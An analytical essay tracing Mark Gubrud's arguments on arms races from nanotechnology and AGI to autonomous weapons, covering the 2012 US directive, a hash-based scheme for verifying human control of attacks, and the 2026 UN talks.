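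Monitoring would work poorly against assemblers that double every 15 minutes. If a country secretly switched its civilian assemblers to making weapons and inspectors took an hour to raise the alarm, it would already be four doublings ahead of a rival with the same starting stock. Limiting stocks would not help much either, since cutting a country's assemblers to a thousandth of their former number would delay its buildup by only ten doublings, or two and a half hours. Monitoring would work much better in the AI-only case, where factories double yearly and inspectors would have months to raise the alarm.

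Besides continued nuclear disarmament, Gubrud thought the most important step governments could take immediately was a global treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit and against targeting objects in space from the ground. He also wanted them to settle who owned the resources of the sea and space before anyone could exploit them.

Gubrud's call to complete nuclear disarmament fits awkwardly with his view that nuclear weapons might restrain countries with assemblers. He acknowledged this, but considered it inexcusable to leave people exposed to nuclear war when the major powers had no serious quarrel.

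In the long run, Gubrud saw no alternative to an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime". He proposed that countries create it by agreement and keep their own local laws, because he feared that a world government could become a tyranny. Bostrom, despite his different forecast, had told the Extropians that an inefficient world government would be worth large sacrifices if it reduced the risk of annihilation.

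### The AGI race in 2025

In 2025, writers on the AGI race kept much of Gubrud's argument but dropped the assemblers. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, like Gubrud, expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate before people can intervene. He also warns that a country might attack because it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller agrees that leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than what it can do.

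Mueller and Gubrud disagree about how wars begin. Gubrud thought that in a confrontation on this scale "a war would find a way to start itself". Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and expects the obvious harm they do to keep deterring great powers. But this evidence comes from wars that people had time to decide on, so it is a weaker guide to machines that react in milliseconds.

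Sarah Kreps rejects Gubrud's fear of speed, arguing that the real danger is uncertainty about rivals' abilities and intentions, and that fast, visible progress would be safer than a long and murky approach to AGI. Both writers draw on the early Cold War, but Kreps blames its crises on uncertainty, while Gubrud emphasizes the arrival of ballistic missiles, which cut warning times to minutes. Greater openness would help where countries exaggerate each other's progress, but it would do little for a country that correctly saw it was 16-to-1 behind.

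Vaynman and Volpe are also pessimistic about monitoring, arguing that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see secret code and data to tell them apart. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and require military AI to carry distinguishing marks or run on separate hardware. Their objection is weaker against Gubrud's plan because he wanted to monitor the mass production of weapons, which is harder to disguise than a change in software.

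In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that one country might gain complete dominance, which Gubrud doubted. Like him, they worry about sensors that expose submarines and defences that stop missiles. But they expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance before it succeeds, first by spying and covertly corrupting the AI's training, then if necessary by cyberattacks or even missile strikes on datacentres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think the threat of sabotage could restrain every side, as the threat of nuclear retaliation has.

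Gubrud listed covert sabotage among the dangers because it blurs the line between confrontation and war. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce this risk by having each side make clear in advance how it would respond. Their plan also depends on targets that are slow to build. A rival has time to find a large datacentre and interfere while it is being built, but might have only hours to stop a buildup by fast assemblers.

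Gubrud and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree most sharply about force. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing in 2025, believe that countries will break treaties not backed by a threat of force, while Gubrud believed that such threats would make countries abandon the treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, possibly by AI systems that report whether a site is complying without revealing its code. Such inspections could ease Vaynman and Volpe's worry about secrets, provided both sides trusted the AI.

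## Gubrud's case for banning autonomous weapons

In a 2015 post for The New Atlantis, Gubrud recalled that he first proposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 1988, nine years before his paper on nanotechnology and war, and did so again in 2002 and 2004. In 2004 he and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann also published an article on military nanotechnology, which covered self-guided missiles and flying mini-robots. They thought all sides would be safer if countries reliably and verifiably contained the more dangerous uses of military nanotechnology. They noted that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted computer systems that could learn and decide for themselves in new situations.

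Gubrud completed a doctorate in experimental physics at Maryland in 2010. By 2013 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), according to the biography for his talk *Stopping Killer Robots*. He now worried about weapons that did not need assemblers. The United States had greatly expanded its use of drones since 2001, and other countries were following.

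### Peace as well as humanity

In *Stopping killer robots* (2014), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Gubrud urged opponents of autonomous weapons to argue that the weapons threaten global peace and security as well as violate principles of humanity. He expected the weapons to be militarily powerful, which would make them dangerous and also make major powers unwilling to seriously consider a ban without heavy pressure from civil society.

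The humanitarian argument for a ban depends partly on how well the machines work. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. In ICRAC's *US killer robot policy*, Gubrud describes a 2003 meeting at which Navy and Pentagon lawyers doubted they could ever approve autonomous weapons, because they assumed robots could not follow such rules. The roboticist Ron Arkin has argued that unemotional machines following rigid programs could behave more ethically than soldiers. Gubrud replied that Arkin had not solved hard problems such as recognizing civilians and judging whether an attack was proportionate. That was a reasonable answer in 2013, but better AI could weaken it.

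John Canning, a Navy scientist who attended the meeting, suggested letting robots attack equipment, including other robots, but not people. This would answer much of the lawyers' objection but do little to keep the peace. A weapon that spares people and reliably destroys missile launchers is very useful for a surprise attack, so a rival would have good reason to fear it.

The argument from peace therefore holds up better as the technology improves. It extends Gubrud's 1997 argument about instability to weapons that countries can build without assemblers. Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that machines can react in fractions of a second, so a force that waits for human decisions may lose its weapons before it can fire them. Each side then has a reason to take humans out of the decision, and two automated forces could escalate a crisis.

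Gubrud also saw signs of an arms race. The US Navy opened a laboratory for autonomous systems in 2012, and Russia established a military robotics laboratory the following year. In 2014 Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of military industries, called on Russian firms to match American achievements and build robots that could strike on their own.

### The 2012 US directive

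In November 2012 Ashton Carter, the US deputy defense secretary, signed Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Many people took it for a restriction on autonomous weapons. A Wired headline said a human would always decide when a robot kills, and others thought the directive imposed a ten-year moratorium. A Pentagon spokesman told Gubrud that the ten-year expiry date was routine and the policy was "not a moratorium on anything".

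The directive required special approval for autonomous weapons meant to target people, or to use physical force such as bullets and bombs against anything. Two undersecretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to certify that such a weapon met requirements for testing, training and reliable controls, both before the Pentagon funded its development and again before the weapon was fielded. Officials could waive any requirement except legal review if there was an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, meant to attack only targets that a human operator had selected, did not need the special approval.

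Gubrud called this a "full-speed-ahead policy". He was right that it was not a moratorium, but his description goes too far. Autonomous weapons needed a sign-off that other weapons did not, and senior officials could block a weapon by refusing to sign.

His criticism of the exemption is stronger. A semi-autonomous weapon could find, track, identify and prioritize targets, and decide when to fire, as long as a human had "selected" them. The directive defined selection as determining that a target was to be engaged, but didn't explain what the operator had to do. Gubrud asked whether it would be enough to say "Go" when the machine presented a target. Developers therefore had an incentive to present advanced weapons as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the two categories and the senior review.

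Gubrud also thought the directive overrode a long-standing reluctance within the military. His examples included the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile designed to loiter over a battlefield and look for anything resembling a target, such as a tank. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2005 amid concerns about its reliability, controllability and legality.

### Autonomy without mystery

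In another Bulletin article, Gubrud (2015) proposed a simpler test, "autonomy without mystery", under which a system is autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, whatever its designers intended. If it does what they wanted, that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". He called a weapon "nearly autonomous" if it automates most of the process but still waits for a human to approve the attack. The Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention.

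Gubrud's main test case was Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. After launch it can avoid unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out the ship it will attack and plan its final approach, all without contact with a human. The Pentagon classifies it as semi-autonomous.

Suppose an officer sends the missile after a particular cruiser. Under the directive's definition, the officer has selected the target and the missile is only carrying out the order. But the missile still has to identify that cruiser. It compares radar and infrared signals with a database, calculates how well they match, and attacks if the score is high enough. Bad weather or enemy countermeasures may degrade the signals, and the designers cannot require complete certainty because the missile would then never hit anything. It might therefore mistake a cruise liner for the cruiser, and nobody could correct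 it. The missile is autonomous by Gubrud's test, which better describes what happens after launch.

Paul Scharre, a principal author of the directive, and Michael Horowitz disagreed. They wanted to focus on the human's decision and not to use the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. They pointed out that the Wren, a Nazi-era torpedo, could home in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If such weapons counted as autonomous, they argued, "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing".

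Gubrud accepted that many existing weapons would count as autonomous, including missiles that find their targets with their own sensors after launch. But he said the controversy was about future weapons, and that a treaty need not ban everything that meets the definition. It could allow all existing types, much as a gun ban might exempt antiques. He preferred instead to list and describe the permitted classes. Other treaties could deal with landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates. Automated defences against incoming munitions could remain if humans supervised them, their range was limited and they did not return fire at the attacker. He would ban the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, or at least strictly limit such weapons.

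This answers the torpedo objection, but countries would still have to agree on the list. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), an ICRAC working paper, Gubrud and Altmann suggested excluding heat-seeking missiles because they are simple enough to call "automatic". Complexity is a matter of degree, so countries could argue over the cutoff just as they argue over what "selected" means. A list is still harder to stretch, because a defence ministry would need other countries' agreement to add an exception to a treaty, whereas it can decide by itself that a new missile is semi-autonomous.

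### How inspectors could check for human control

The same drone might wait for an operator's command or attack by itself, depending on a software setting. Armed forces would not let foreign inspectors read their code, and could install different software after an inspection anyway. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking whether a human had ordered each attack. An international treaty organization would collect the evidence as follows:

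1. The operator's console records the moments up to and including the commands to select and attack the target. The record includes what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The country keeps this record.
2. A computer calculates a hash of the record, a short code that acts as a digital seal. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
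3. A "glass box" on the console stores the hash with a time stamp for the attack command. Its hardware and software are open to inspection, hence the name. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time stamp together a "use of force identifier".
4. The console sends this identifier to a second glass box on the weapon immediately after the attack. The second box also records when the weapon fired, and a hash of the weapon's own data.
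5. Inspectors periodically download the contents of the glass boxes. If they later suspect an autonomous attack, they ask the country for the original record and check it against the stored hash.

For example, suppose twelve drones hit a row of radar stations within one second, and the country that owned them complains that no human could have reacted so fast. Several months later, the treaty organization investigates one of the drones. The console's time stamp shows that the attack command came at 14:03:07, and the drone's glass box shows that it fired at 14:03:08. The box also contains the console's identifier. The organization then asks for the record and calculates its hash.

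| Possible finding | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The drone fired, but neither box contains an identifier for a command | The attack was autonomous, or the equipment failed |
| The command's time stamp is later than the firing | The command did not cause the attack |
| The record's hash does not match the stored one | Someone has altered or replaced the record |
| Everything matches, and the video shows the operator examining the target | A human controlled the attack |
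| Everything matches, but the operator approved all twelve attacks in one second | A human gave the commands but had no time to judge them |

The last case shows why inspectors need the record itself as well as the hash. Gubrud did not consider human control meaningful if operators merely approve a machine's decisions. Gubrud and Altmann wanted countries to be able to reveal only selected details, but a single hash can verify only the complete record. A country could hash the video, commands and other parts separately, so that inspectors could verify one part without seeing the rest.

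### What the scheme would miss

A drone with a hidden autonomous mode that it had never used would pass every check. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is virtually impossible to prove that no such mode exists. They relied instead on the extensive development and testing that a powerful autonomous weapon would probably need, which would be hard to hide. But a country could do some of this work on permitted drones by running targeting software in the background while human operators did the firing, then comparing the targets the software selected with theirs. The records would correctly show that humans controlled every attack. Large exercises with autonomous swarms would be harder to hide.

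A matching hash also shows only that nobody has changed the record since the console sealed it. A country might still have fed the console a staged video. The glass box on the weapon would make this harder, as would the physical keys that Gubrud and Altmann wanted operators and commanders to carry. But they admitted it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud argued that if countries combined the scheme with routine inspections and their own intelligence, none would find the uncertain military benefits of cheating worth the risk. This is plausible for a country that uses a few autonomous drones in a limited war and cares about its reputation, but much less so for one that expects a surprise attack to win a major war, because the inquiry would come too late. The working paper was more cautious. It described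 its measures as sufficient for weapons aimed at people and nonstrategic military targets, but said that strategic threats might need stronger ones. The scheme therefore supports the humanitarian argument more than the argument from peace.

In 2024, Altmann extended the idea to weapons that destroy themselves, and their glass boxes, when they attack. These weapons would send their data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would calculate and store both hashes. He also suggested that inspectors select some attacks at random and investigate others when there were signs of cheating, such as very fast reactions or more separate swarms than the available operators could control. Countries would usually hand over the records within about a year, once the information no longer affected the fighting.

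Altmann thought the extra cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. He acknowledged that researchers still had to build and test the system and study ways to cheat it. The scheme also has a military drawback. The operator needs a working link to the weapon, so a drone whose link was jammed would not be allowed to fire. Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that one attraction of autonomous weapons is that they can operate when the signal is lost.

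Without such records, outsiders often cannot tell whether a human was in control. The Red Cross wrote in August 2026 that autonomous weapons were already a reality. But before the treaty conference that November, Swissinfo reported that neither the Red Cross nor the UN could confirm that anyone had used one. There were reports of AI-equipped drones in Ukraine, but humans might still have controlled the attacks.

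### The UN talks in late 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using the weapons. An expert group began work in 2023 on elements of a possible agreement and reached consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

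The group's report affirms that countries need human judgement and control to comply with international law. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, which Gubrud and Altmann wanted a treaty to cover in the hope of catching violations before anyone used the weapons. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, which regulates conduct in war and so has little to do with Gubrud's fear that these weapons would make war more likely.

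By then 76 countries supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, or about 55%. When the convention's review conference opened on 16 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (UN News, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026).

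The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Magnus Løvold, of the advocacy organization Lex International, describes the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A majority supported an early proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the last night, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected even to this, and countries finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They kept the 2028 deadline, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but any party can still block the result.

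Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that some observers and former military officials want countries to consider a separate process outside the convention. About 100 countries favour binding rules, so they could write a treaty without Russian or American consent. Such a treaty might establish a norm against machines attacking people, but it would not bind the major powers whose arms race Gubrud most wanted to prevent. Blanchard reported before the conference that some policymakers also see value in non-binding steps, such as political declarations and legal guidance, because these can influence behaviour. Altmann's records could be part of this voluntary approach, since countries could start giving hashes of their attack records to a trusted intermediary before agreeing on a treaty.
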